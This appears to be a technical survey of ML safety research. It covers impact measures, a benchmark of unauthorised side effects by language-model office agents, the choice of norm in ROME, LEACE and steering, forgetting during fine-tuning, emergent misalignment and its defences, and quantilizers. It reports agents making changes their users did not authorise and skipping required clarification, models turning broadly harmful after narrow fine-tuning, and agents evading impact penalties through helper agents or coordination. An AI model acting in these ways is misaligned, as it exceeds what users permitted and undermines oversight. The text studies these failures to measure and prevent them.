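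These choices don't determine which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for the mass of its waste. The AI might choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Krakovna thinks a measure with no information about human preferences probably can't be useful.

One reason to limit an agent's impact rather than simply teach it human values, according to Naiff and Goel, is that people agree more about how large a change is than about whether it is good. Overestimating that impact is also less dangerous than underestimating it, since the agent merely gets less done.

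Using "doing nothing" as the baseline also causes problems. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. Against that baseline, spilling coffee on the seats doesn't count as a side effect, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but somebody would have to write a new baseline for every task.

An agent might also get around the penalty by building a second agent. Attainable utility measures what the first agent can do, so a powerful helper outside its control may not count as a gain in power. Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's conclusion that a helper can defeat limits on gaining ability, but not limits on losing it. They add that limits on losing ability aren't safe either, because a sufficiently powerful agent could have a huge impact and still keep all of its own options open.

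Measures based on the state of the world, like the one Armstrong and Levinstein propose, don't depend on who made the change, but they do depend on what other agents do in the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein use this dependence in an example where two AIs each compute one coordinate for a laser that must deflect an asteroid. Each AI cares only about worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI can give the right answer and still count as low-impact. By the same reasoning, several agents could do serious harm together while each counts as low-impact.

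Finally, the designer has to set the strength of the penalty. The natural approach is to start with a penalty so strong that the agent does nothing, then weaken it gradually. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single step could take the agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe setting in between, since even the news that the AI had done something could have large effects.

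### Side effects of language-model agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks that test language-model agents on office software, including email, calendars and support tickets. Its baseline is the set of changes the user has authorised rather than inaction, even though inaction has an obvious definition for these agents, which is making no changes. Each task lists the authorised changes, and a program counts any other change as a side effect. For example, if the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, the agent may not also comment on the internal ticket about the same outage.

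Across 11 models and 2,211 runs, the agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. About half of these runs had effects visible outside the organisation. The agents also made unauthorised changes in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, and a test that checked only for success would have missed these.

Much of this comes from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two. The agent should ask which one the user means before changing anything, as its instructions require. The models went ahead without asking in 38.8% of these runs. Ambiguous tasks have no goal to fail, so they automatically count as successful, which inflates the 12.8%. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs had side effects, with a 95% interval of 2.2% to 6.4%.

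The rate of unauthorised changes varied much more between models than the success rate did. Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 5.5% of runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%, while their success rates were 85.6% and 90.5%. The rate also seemed to depend on what the target was connected to. It was 9.4% when the target stood alone, 22.1% when it belonged to something larger, such as a series of meetings, and 21.0% when related items sat in other tools. These tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the connections caused the difference.

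A list of authorised changes avoids several of the problems above. The agent isn't responsible for what other people do, and it can't lower its score by undoing its own work. But someone has to write the list for every task, and impact measures were originally meant to spare designers that work. The headline rate also has the same defect as unreachability, because a run counts once however much damage the agent does. Cancelling a series of meetings counts the same as adding one stray comment to a ticket. Reachability could help tell such cases apart, since an agent can usually delete a comment but can't recall an email that a customer has already read.

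## Does the choice of norm change the answer?

A norm is a way of measuring length, and a weighting matrix defines one. In the first two-entry example, replacing the identity with diag(1, 100) moved nearly all of the change into one entry, but for two of the best-known methods, most of the choice of norm has no effect. *LEACE* proves that its eraser makes the smallest change under every fixed weighting matrix at once. Kwon and colleagues prove that ROME's edit is the same however the designer weights the layer's outputs, and one short argument proves both results.

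### One proof for editing and erasure

Both methods add a matrix Δ to an existing matrix. For ROME this is the weight matrix W, and for LEACE it is the identity, which leaves activations as they are. The output for an input x then shifts by Δx. Let M be the weighting matrix for these shifts, and let A be the average of xx' over the population of inputs. The average cost is

> E[(Δx)'M(Δx)] = tr(MΔAΔ'),

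where tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries.

The goal has the form Δk = r. In ROME, k is the subject's key and r is the gap between the new value and the old one. In LEACE, with inputs shifted to have mean zero, k is the covariance vector c and r is −c. The cheapest matrix that meets the goal is

> Δ* = r k'A⁻¹ / (k'A⁻¹k),

which doesn't contain M. To see why, write any other matrix that meets the goal as Δ* + D, where Dk = 0. It costs

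> tr(MΔ*AΔ*') + 2 tr(MΔ*AD') + tr(MDAD').

In the middle term, A cancels A⁻¹, so Δ*AD' equals r(Dk)'/(k'A⁻¹k). This is zero because Dk is zero, so the middle term is zero whatever M is. The last term is the average of (Dx)'M(Dx), which is never negative. So no choice of D lowers the total.

The goal constrains what Δ does to certain inputs, while M only weights the outputs. In output coordinates where M is diagonal, each row of Δ produces one output and can be chosen independently of the others. M then multiplies each row's contribution to the total size of Δ by a fixed number. Making each row as small as the goal allows therefore minimizes the total, whatever the multipliers are. If M gives some output direction zero weight, other matrices can have the same total as Δ*, but none can have a smaller one.

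The proof also works for several goals at once. The task-preserving eraser of Holstege and colleagues also requires Δ to send the covariance with the task label to zero. This is another condition on inputs, so their solution doesn't depend on M either.

A change can be the smallest under every M and still be large, or harm other features. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 features into four dimensions and reconstruct them. In some of these networks, they made two features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions. Erasing B with LEACE raised the average squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.044, almost as much as deleting the shared direction outright.

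They also prove a lower bound for less extreme cases. If the cosine between the two directions is ρ, a linear map that deletes one and keeps the other exactly must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is 1.7 for ρ = 0.8 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99. The bound follows from the two requirements alone, so changing the weighting matrix can't relax it.

### The population still matters

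The matrix A stays in the formula, so the answer still depends on which inputs the designer averages over. In the two-input example of ROME's edit, the key was (1, 0), the gap was 1, and the two entries of a typical key had a correlation of 0.8. If the variances stay the same and the correlation is s, the edit is (1, −s). Changing the correlation from 0.8 to −0.5 therefore changes the edit from (1, −0.8) to (1, 0.5).

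| Population used for the edit | Edit | Disturbance in the first population | Disturbance in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, −0.8) | 0.36 | 2.44 |
| Second | (1, 0.5) | 2.05 | 0.75 |
| Equal mixture | (1, −0.15) | 0.78 | 1.17 |

The shortest edit, (1, 0), causes a disturbance of 1 in both populations. Using the wrong population's covariance can therefore be much worse than using none.

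Kwon and colleagues tested the effect of the population on OLMo-2, a model whose developers published its training data. They estimated C from the model's pretraining mixture, which is about 95% web text and 0.1% Wikipedia. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, the model scored 48.5% on GSM8K, compared with 35.2% when C came from the usual Wikipedia sample. The edits generalized slightly less well, as accuracy on rephrased questions fell from 44.3% to 38.6%.

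The score on HumanEval, a test of programming, rose from 14.0% to 23.8%. The computer code in the mixture probably explains little of this gain, because the score reached 23.2% with a different sample of Wikipedia and no other sources. The score on GSM8K with that sample was only 37.8%, so the broader mixture seems to have helped with mathematics.

When the model writes its own sample, the choice of first token affects the preservation score. Starting each text with a random token gave an average score of 0.607 across six benchmarks, compared with 0.544 for the standard start-of-text marker. With the standard marker, the model often used stock openings such as "Certainly!", which made the sample less varied.

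### Goals that leave the output open

The proof relies on the goal fixing r completely. Putting Δ* back into the cost gives

> r'Mr / (k'A⁻¹k).

If the goal only requires some score β'r to equal b, the designer still has to choose r. The choice that gives the smallest edit is bM⁻¹β/(β'M⁻¹β), which is the single-goal formula, so M matters again. ROME doesn't involve this choice when it writes the edit, because its earlier search has already fixed the new value. That search penalizes KL divergence, so a preference about the model's predictions can still affect the value, but not the formula that writes it.

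A steering vector d is the simplest case of an open goal. The requirement q'd = b and the weighting M apply to the same vector, so the cross term vanishes only if Md is a multiple of q. Changing M therefore generally changes the d that meets this condition.

Wang and colleagues, who developed FishBack, derive the cost of using the wrong matrix. If G is the correct weighting and the designer uses M, the cost is

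> (q'M⁻¹GM⁻¹q)(q'G⁻¹q) / (q'M⁻¹q)²

times the minimum. Take G = diag(1, 100) and q = (1, 1). Setting the second weight to 10, a tenth of its correct value, raises the cost by 67%. Setting it to 1,000, ten times too high, raises the cost by less than 1%, because steering can meet the goal almost entirely through the first entry. With q = (0.1, 1) the first entry is much less useful, and the same overestimate costs 67%.

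The extra change to the model's predictions is half the squared length, under G, of the difference between the two steering vectors. A vector can therefore point far from the best one and add little change, if the difference lies in directions that barely affect the predictions. In the deepest layers tested of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, how q was spread across G's eigenvectors predicted FishBack's advantage in individual cases, with rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.62. In the early layers the correlation was near zero, even though the advantage was larger. The theory limits how large the benefit can be, but it doesn't yet explain much of the variation in those layers.

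Weight edits can also have open goals. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to give the new answers without specifying what any layer should return. At each step, it removes the part of the update that would affect the model's existing predictions most. It estimates how sensitive those predictions are to a change in each direction by multiplying an input-side eigenvalue by an output-side one. If these are 10 and 0.0001, the product is 0.001, so CrispEdit could allow a change that a rule based on inputs alone would forbid.

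Ikram and colleagues compared the matrices by training a small network on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing, with different restrictions on the second round of training. Restrictions that included output sensitivity gave a better trade-off between the two tasks than activation covariance did. This is good evidence that output sensitivity matters for open goals, though only in a small image classifier.

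The difference was also large in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After 3,000 edits from a question-answering dataset, the model edited with CrispEdit gave the new answer 80.5% of the time and scored 76.0% on GSM8K, compared with 73.5% before editing. The model edited with Adam-NSCL, which restricts training by activation covariance alone, gave the new answer 16.6% of the time and scored 39.5% on GSM8K.

MEMIT's soft goal is an intermediate case. MEMIT applies the same unweighted squared error to missed targets and to disturbance. Weighting both by M would leave the edit unchanged, because M would multiply every part of a row's cost equally. Weighting only the disturbance would change it. In coordinates where M is diagonal, an output with weight m would move the fraction

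> k'C⁻¹k / (λm + k'C⁻¹k)

of the way to its target. In the two-input example with λ = 1, that is 74% for m = 1 and 22% for m = 10.

### Restricted edits

The proof also assumes that the designer may add any D with Dk = 0. Orthogonal projections don't allow this, because their matrices are symmetric, so changing one row usually forces a change in another. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* uses orthogonal projections anyway, to preserve the distances between embeddings.

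With this restriction, the best eraser can depend on M. In the two-coordinate erasure example, the coordinates have a correlation of 0.8 and the concept correlates only with x₁. Just two orthogonal projections erase it: one sets x₁ to zero, and the other sets both coordinates to zero. Compare their costs under the identity and under

> M = [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]],

which makes it cheap to move both coordinates together.

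| Eraser | Cost under the identity | Cost under M |
|---|---|---|
| Set x₁ to zero | 1 | 1 |
| Set both to zero | 2 | 0.56 |
| LEACE | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The better projection under the identity is the worse one under M. LEACE is cheapest under both, as the theorem requires.

### Weightings that vary with the input

*LEACE* describes M as a local approximation to a measure such as KL divergence. But the theorem covers only a matrix M that is the same for every input, and the Fisher metric changes from one activation to the next. The theorem therefore doesn't show that LEACE minimises the average KL divergence of the model's predictions, even for small changes.

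The proof fails if we replace M with G(x), the pullback Fisher metric at x. The middle term becomes twice the average of (Δ*x)'G(x)(Dx). Since G(x) varies with x, we can't take it outside the average, and A no longer appears separately to cancel A⁻¹. The term still vanishes if G(x) and xx' can be averaged separately. Kwon and colleagues make this kind of assumption when they relate their result to the Fisher metric, so their result applies to average KL divergence only as far as the assumption is accurate.

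With a single output, G(x) is just a number g(x), and the cost of an edit d is

> d' E[g(x)xx'] d.

Inputs with more sensitive predictions count for more, exactly as if the population contained more of them. For the equal mixture of the two populations above, the best edit was (1, −0.15). If predictions are nine times as sensitive in the second population, the effective correlation is (0.8 − 9 × 0.5)/10 = −0.37, and the best edit becomes (1, 0.37). Under this weighting, the original edit's squared norm is 31% larger.

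It isn't clear how large this effect is in practice. In the digits-and-clothing test, approximations that make the split performed nearly as well as the full matrix. This suggests the error is modest in that network, but language models may behave differently.

### Which choices can change the answer

A designer can ignore the output-side weighting and concentrate on the population if a method meets three conditions. Its goal must fix the whole output for the chosen inputs, each row of the change must be able to vary freely, and the weighting must be the same for every input. If any of these conditions fails, the weighting may change the answer and needs its own justification.

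| Method | Cannot change the answer | Can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, once it has chosen the new value | Any fixed weighting of the layer's outputs | The population behind C |
| MEMIT | A fixed output weighting applied to both misses and disturbance | The population; a weighting of the disturbance alone |
| LEACE and its task-preserving extension | Any fixed weighting of the activations | The population; a Fisher metric that varies with the input |
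| Erasure by orthogonal projection | Multiplying the weighting by a constant | The relative weights of different directions |
| Steering that only matches class means | Any fixed weighting of the activations | The texts that define the two classes |
| Steering one activation towards a required score | Multiplying the weighting by a constant | The relative weights of different directions |
| CrispEdit | Multiplying the weighting by a constant | The population; the sensitivity of the predictions |

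## Which distance forecasts side effects in fine-tuned models?

When the choice of distance changes an intervention, a designer needs evidence for preferring one distance over another. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a new task, can provide some. Researchers can fine-tune a model hundreds of times with different settings, record several distances for each run, and see which one best predicts forgetting, the loss of older abilities.

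Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two kinds of fine-tuning in *RL's Razor*. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards the correct ones. They trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They measured forgetting with six unrelated benchmarks for the language model and a drawer-opening task for the robot.

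Models trained with reinforcement learning improved on the new task while their scores on old tasks barely changed. With supervised fine-tuning, models improved on the new task only by losing more of their old abilities, and the loss was steepest for mathematics.

### Nine candidate predictors

Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more training runs to find out what predicts forgetting than they could do with a language model, so they used a small network and a task called ParityMNIST. The network has to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers for a picture of a 4. They pretrained the network on this task and on recognising pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. They collected about 500 results for each training method, including some from partway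 through training.

The table gives R², the share of the variance in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability.

| Object compared | Distance | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions on digits | KL divergence, old to new | 0.96 |
| Predictions on digits | KL divergence, new to old | 0.93 |
| Predictions on digits | Total variation | 0.80 |
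| Predictions on digits | Euclidean | 0.56 |
| Activations | Sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |
| Activations | Euclidean | 0.55 |
| Weights | Sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Weights | Squared length under the Fisher metric | 0.58 |
| Weights | Largest singular value of the change | 0.58 |

The order of the arguments in KL divergence makes little difference here. But comparing predictions isn't enough by itself, because Euclidean distance between probabilities forecasts side effects no better than two of the weight measures.

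The Fisher result is surprising because Shenfeld and colleagues computed that matrix from inputs of the old task, so for small changes it should approximate the KL divergence on the task the network forgot. The changes may have been too large for the approximation to hold. The table has no row for the KL divergence on the clothing pictures, which would have been the natural comparison.

Another way to measure distance is to count the weights that changed. In one set of experiments, reinforcement learning appeared to change only a few weights, but this was because a 16-bit number format rounded small updates away. Models trained with 32-bit numbers performed identically to the 16-bit ones, and their changes were no longer limited to a few weights.

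For the language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report a fit only for KL divergence, with an R² of 0.71, so the ranking of the nine measures is based on one small network.

### Changing the labels

Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the training labels to test whether a smaller divergence causes less forgetting, which a correlation alone can't show. Suppose any even digit counts as a correct answer for an image of a 4, and the pretrained network gives 16% probability to each even digit and 4% to each odd one. Training it to always answer 0 makes it fully correct, with a new-to-old divergence of ln(1/0.16), or 1.83 nats. Training it to give each even digit 20% also makes it fully correct, but the divergence is only ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats.

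The second option, called the oracle distribution, gives the wrong labels zero probability and keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the right ones. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network on both tasks, so the training method itself doesn't seem to determine how much a model forgets.

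Reinforcement learning gets close to the oracle because it mostly reweights answers that the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, it converges to the one with the smallest new-to-old divergence of all the fully correct policies. Real networks don't generally meet those conditions.

The oracle test is good evidence that training targets close to the old predictions reduce forgetting. It is weaker evidence that KL divergence forecasts forgetting better than the other distances do, because such targets also give the network less to learn, so its weights and activations probably change less too.

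One measure of representations also distinguished reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues took models with similar accuracy on the new task and compared which Wikipedia paragraphs each model represented as neighbours before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

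### A weaker correlation

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters forget less when trained with reinforcement learning. But the correlation between forgetting and the old-to-new KL divergence on the new task was only 0.52, which gives an R² of 0.27, well below the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*.

They trained on three tasks: IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU, and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, on the tasks the model wasn't trained on, including two safety tests. One supervised version used the model's own correct answers, and the other used answers from a larger model. The table gives the divergence and then the drop for the two smallest models.

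| Model and new task | Supervised, own answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
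| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from pooling tasks whose divergences are on very different scales. On Countdown, a model with a divergence of 70.6 showed no forgetting, while on MMLU, a model with a divergence of 3.0 showed a drop of 14 points. Divergence and forgetting have a correlation of 0.52 across all 18 results in the table, but 0.75 within IFEval and 0.90 within both MMLU and Countdown.

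These higher correlations mostly reflect the gap between reinforcement learning and the two supervised versions. Of the two supervised versions, the one with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of the six rows. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so noise may explain some of these reversals, but probably not all.

The difference in forgetting between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may depend on how the hyperparameters are tuned. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) repeated experiments from both research groups and had trouble reproducing the reported amount of forgetting. Supervised runs with similar gains on the new task could differ greatly in how much of the old abilities they retained, even when only the learning rate and batch size differed. A useful distance would have to distinguish between such runs, which is harder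 than distinguishing supervised fine-tuning from reinforcement learning.

A third test gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned two models on invented news or biomedical documents and measured forgetting on IFEval and competition mathematics. Forgetting correlated positively with KL divergence after training on the news documents (0.22 to 0.54), but three of the four correlations were negative after training on the biomedical documents. Each correlation comes from only six runs, so a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.9.

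The same paper has a clearer result about which skills get worse. Fine-tuning did the most damage to skills the models had gained late in training, when their developers turned them from predictors of text into assistants. The correlation between a skill's earlier gain and its later loss was at least 0.83 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. A single divergence can't forecast which skills will get worse, because it has the same value for every skill.

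### Which prompts to measure on

It is a little odd that predictions about digits should forecast mistakes about clothing. The known guarantees concern the old task instead. *TMS* (2026) proves that for any score between 0 and 1, fine-tuning changes the average by at most

> the average of √(2 KL(new‖old)),

where the divergence covers whole responses to the prompts that test the old ability. If the divergence is 0.005 nats on every prompt, the score can change by at most 0.1. At 0.5 nats the limit is 1, so the theorem no longer rules anything out.

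No such bound holds for a divergence measured on the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that limiting this divergence can prevent forgetting only if the new inputs are close enough to the old ones. This could help explain why the correlation varies so much between studies.

Shenfeld and colleagues chose the new task because nobody can list all the old tasks of a large model. Another option is to have the model generate the old inputs. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. A strong KL penalty on these samples led to the least forgetting of the methods they compared, and the samples worked about as well as real data from the old tasks.

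Distances between activations may also predict side effects better than the ParityMNIST table suggests. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied a model that matches images to text. Changes in the model's representations of a few hundred images, measured after one pass through the training data, predicted how the runs would rank in later forgetting. Weight change predicted forgetting poorly. Among the runs that learned one new task about equally well, the run with the smallest weight change kept only 23.0% of the old ability, while another kept 86.2%. Weight size can still be informative, since growth in a matrix's norm helped explain why models collapsed after thousands of knowledge edits.

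### When the smaller weight change is the broader one

Ranking two changes by weight distance can also put them in the wrong order. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Models they trained to write code with hidden security flaws sometimes suggested self-harm in reply to everyday questions.

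*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) describes an explanation by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in only one domain, and that the broad solution is also more stable. A KL penalty can suppress the broad behaviour, but the behaviour returns after a little training without the penalty.

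A two-feature model shows how this can happen. The first feature represents the assistant's general character and equals 2 in every prompt. The second marks medical prompts and equals 1 in those and 0 elsewhere, so a medical prompt is (2, 1) and an ordinary prompt is (2, 0). A weight change d = (d₁, d₂) shifts the model's tendency to give harmful answers to a prompt x by d'x. If training on bad medical advice has to shift this tendency by 5 on medical prompts, then 2d₁ + d₂ must equal 5.

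| Weight change | Squared length | Shift on medical prompts | Shift on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest, (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| General character only, (2.5, 0) | 6.25 | 5 | 5 |
| Medical feature only, (0, 5) | 25 | 5 | 0 |

The change that is harmless for ordinary prompts is also the longest, so a penalty on weight size pushes the model towards the broader behaviour. Ordinary gradient descent does the same without any penalty. Each step runs along (2, 1), the medical prompt, so training that starts from zero ends at the shortest change. If a penalty has held the model at (0, 5), further training without it moves the weights along (2, 1), and every additional shift of 5 on medical prompts causes a shift of 4 on ordinary ones.

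All three changes shift the model's outputs on the medical prompts equally, so only a divergence measured on ordinary prompts can distinguish them.

The ranking depends on the first feature being stronger. If the two values were swapped, making a medical prompt (1, 2) and an ordinary prompt (1, 0), the shortest change would shift ordinary prompts by only 1.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides some evidence that this kind of overlap matters in real models. The researchers recorded the original model's activations for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts. The overlap between these activations helped explain which test prompts would later get misaligned answers. The researchers also tried 29 learning schedules for one model and dataset, and none combined equally low training loss with better behaviour elsewhere. This is consistent with the narrow solution being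 hard to reach by ordinary training.

But emergent misalignment may not be very stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. In those experiments, the model's representations drifted back and forth throughout training whether it was becoming more or less aligned, so the size of the drift would have been a poor warning sign of misalignment.

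### Five defences compared

Kaczér and colleagues tested defences that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its models:

- A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on the training examples close to the original model's.
- LDIFS penalises the squared Euclidean distance between old and new activations on those examples.
- Persona vectors steer the model towards evil during training only, so that its weights don't need to move that way to fit the data.
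- Inoculation prompting has a similar aim, but uses an instruction to be evil instead of a vector.
- Interleaving mixes in harmless examples from other subjects. The best version, Interleaving++, picks those that misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful examples: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. The table averages the results over the four sets. Broad misalignment is the share of harmful answers to general questions, and narrow misalignment is the share within the trained subject. They want narrow misalignment to stay high, because this indicates that the model can still learn its task with the defence in place. The last two columns give accuracy after training on harmless tasks, which were arithmetic with the plus and times signs swapped, and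 questions in Faroese.

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% | 39.5% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 22.8% | 34.9% | 48.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 43.0% |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36.1% | 40.3% |

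The KL penalty nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but it also halved narrow misalignment and prevented the model from learning the swapped arithmetic. That task requires confident answers to which the original model assigns very low probability, so any model that learns it must have a large KL divergence from the original. The penalty did no harm when the model learned Faroese, which was also new to it, so it is hard to predict which customers the penalty would affect badly.

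A weaker KL penalty was more selective. At 30% of the strength used in the table, broad misalignment fell to 10.7% while narrow misalignment stayed at 34.4%. This may be because ordinary prompts receive only part of the shift, as in the two-feature model, so a small reduction could bring many of their answers back below the threshold for harm.

The LDIFS penalty changed almost nothing, including how well the model learned the harmful task. Kaczér and colleagues varied its strength by a factor of 100 and saw little effect, so it may have been too weak throughout to restrain training. If so, its failure isn't evidence against measuring distance in activations.

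Interleaving++ has no explicit distance, but it changes the population by adding prompts from outside the trained subject. In the two-feature model, adding an ordinary prompt whose shift must be zero forces d₁ to 0, which leaves the narrow solution, (0, 5). This fits the results well, since Interleaving++ removed most of the broad misalignment and none of the narrow misalignment. It still had side effects, as 13.4% of answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 1.3% under the KL penalty and 18.1% without any defence.

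Persona vectors did well in the table but badly with reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on GSM8K, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 91% with either no defence or randomly chosen interleaved examples, and to 88% with a KL penalty. With persona vectors at the strength used in the table, accuracy fell to 38%.

Most of these figures come from single runs. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the KL penalty and persona vectors remained effective. Inoculation prompting worked much better than in the smaller model, cutting broad misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5%. Interleaving++ also reached 4.5%, so it no longer outperformed the KL penalty, which reached 2.8%.

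### An experiment that could settle it

The comparison of defences can't show which distance to trust, because the methods differ in both the distance they penalise and the prompts they measure it on. A better experiment would vary the two separately. Researchers could penalise either KL divergence or changes in activations, and measure each on either the training examples or ordinary prompts with answers from the original model. That gives four conditions, and a penalty on weight distance, which needs no prompts, would be a fifth.

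Researchers would have to tune every penalty until all the models did equally well on the new task. Otherwise, heavier training would increase both the damage and every distance, the same problem that weakened the correlation for COAST's damage measure. They should also compare runs within one training method, because most of the correlation in Chen and colleagues' results came from differences between methods. Finally, they would need to test for damage to abilities that were not used to choose the prompts or the penalties.

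The most informative cases would be pairs of models that have learned the same narrow task equally well, one with broad side effects and one without. In the two-feature model, weight distance ranks such a pair in the wrong order, KL divergence on the training prompts ranks them equally, and KL divergence on ordinary prompts ranks them correctly. If real pairs behave the same way, and the activation and KL penalties both work better on ordinary prompts than either does on the training examples, then the choice of prompts matters more than the choice between activations and predictions. If the KL penalty works better than the activation penalty on both sets of prompts, the improvement comes from the choice of distance.

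## Is a small average change enough?

Most of the distances so far are averages over tokens, prompts or states. An average can stay small while a few cases change enormously. For example, RMU preserved the model's responses to most everyday instructions but made it produce gibberish on a few. The alternative is a distance that limits how much any single case can change.

The two are easiest to compare for an agent that must stay close to a trusted policy, which is a way of choosing actions that the designer already accepts, such as imitating a careful person. Suppose the trusted policy takes some disastrous action with probability p₀, one in a million, and a new policy must stay within a KL divergence of 1 nat, measured from new to old. The cheapest way to raise the action's probability to p is to shrink all the others in proportion, which costs

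> p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

At p = 0.095, the first term is 0.095 × 11.46 = 1.09 and the second is 0.905 × (−0.0998) = −0.09, so the total is almost 1. The limit therefore allows the probability of the disaster to rise 95,000-fold, to 9.5%.

If instead no action may become more than e (about 2.7) times as likely as before, the probability of the disaster can rise only to about 2.7 in a million. This cap is strictly tighter than the KL limit, because if no log ratio exceeds 1, their average can't exceed 1 either.

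Chi-squared divergence lies between KL divergence and a ratio cap in strictness. It is the average ratio of new to old probability, taken under the new policy, minus 1. A ratio cap of e limits it to at most e − 1, or about 1.72, and any policy within that limit has a KL divergence of at most 1 nat.

| Limit on the new policy | Highest possible probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, old to new, 1 nat | 63% |
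| KL divergence, new to old, 1 nat | 9.5% |
| Chi-squared divergence, 1.72 | 0.13% |
| Probability ratio, e | 0.00027% |

The old-to-new limit is the loosest because it averages under the trusted policy, which almost never takes the disastrous action.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent with a ratio cap in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A q-quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's actions by estimated utility, keeps the actions that make up the top fraction q of the probability, and picks at random from those. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best 10% of the trusted policy's choices.

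Dropping the other actions multiplies the probability of those that remain by 1/q, so no action's probability P(a) exceeds P₀(a)/q, where P₀ is the trusted policy. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

> Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P₀(a) c(a).

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times, even if the designer doesn't know what the costs are. Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee achieves higher expected utility. The guarantee has to hold even when the cost falls on a single action, so the ratio cap must apply to every action. The best policy under that cap gives the highest-utility actions as much probability as the cap allows.

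A quantilizer with q = 1/e has a KL divergence of exactly 1 nat from the trusted policy, the same divergence as the policy that causes the disaster 9.5% of the time. If the disaster costs a million units, the expected cost is 1 unit under the trusted policy, at most 2.7 units under the quantilizer, and 95,000 units under the other policy.

A simple approximation is to sample n actions from the trusted policy and take the best. An action can be chosen only if it appears in the sample, which happens with probability at most n times P₀(a), so the ratio cap is n. But a cap of a million would require a million samples.

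The guarantee weakens when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose the trusted policy chooses between two equally likely options 20 times, so each sequence of choices has a probability of about one in a million. An agent that quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.5 always takes the option that looks better, so one sequence becomes certain. Each choice only doubles the probability of the option taken, but these ratios multiply over the sequence. Capping the ratio for each token of a language model's response therefore gives very little protection for the response as a whole.

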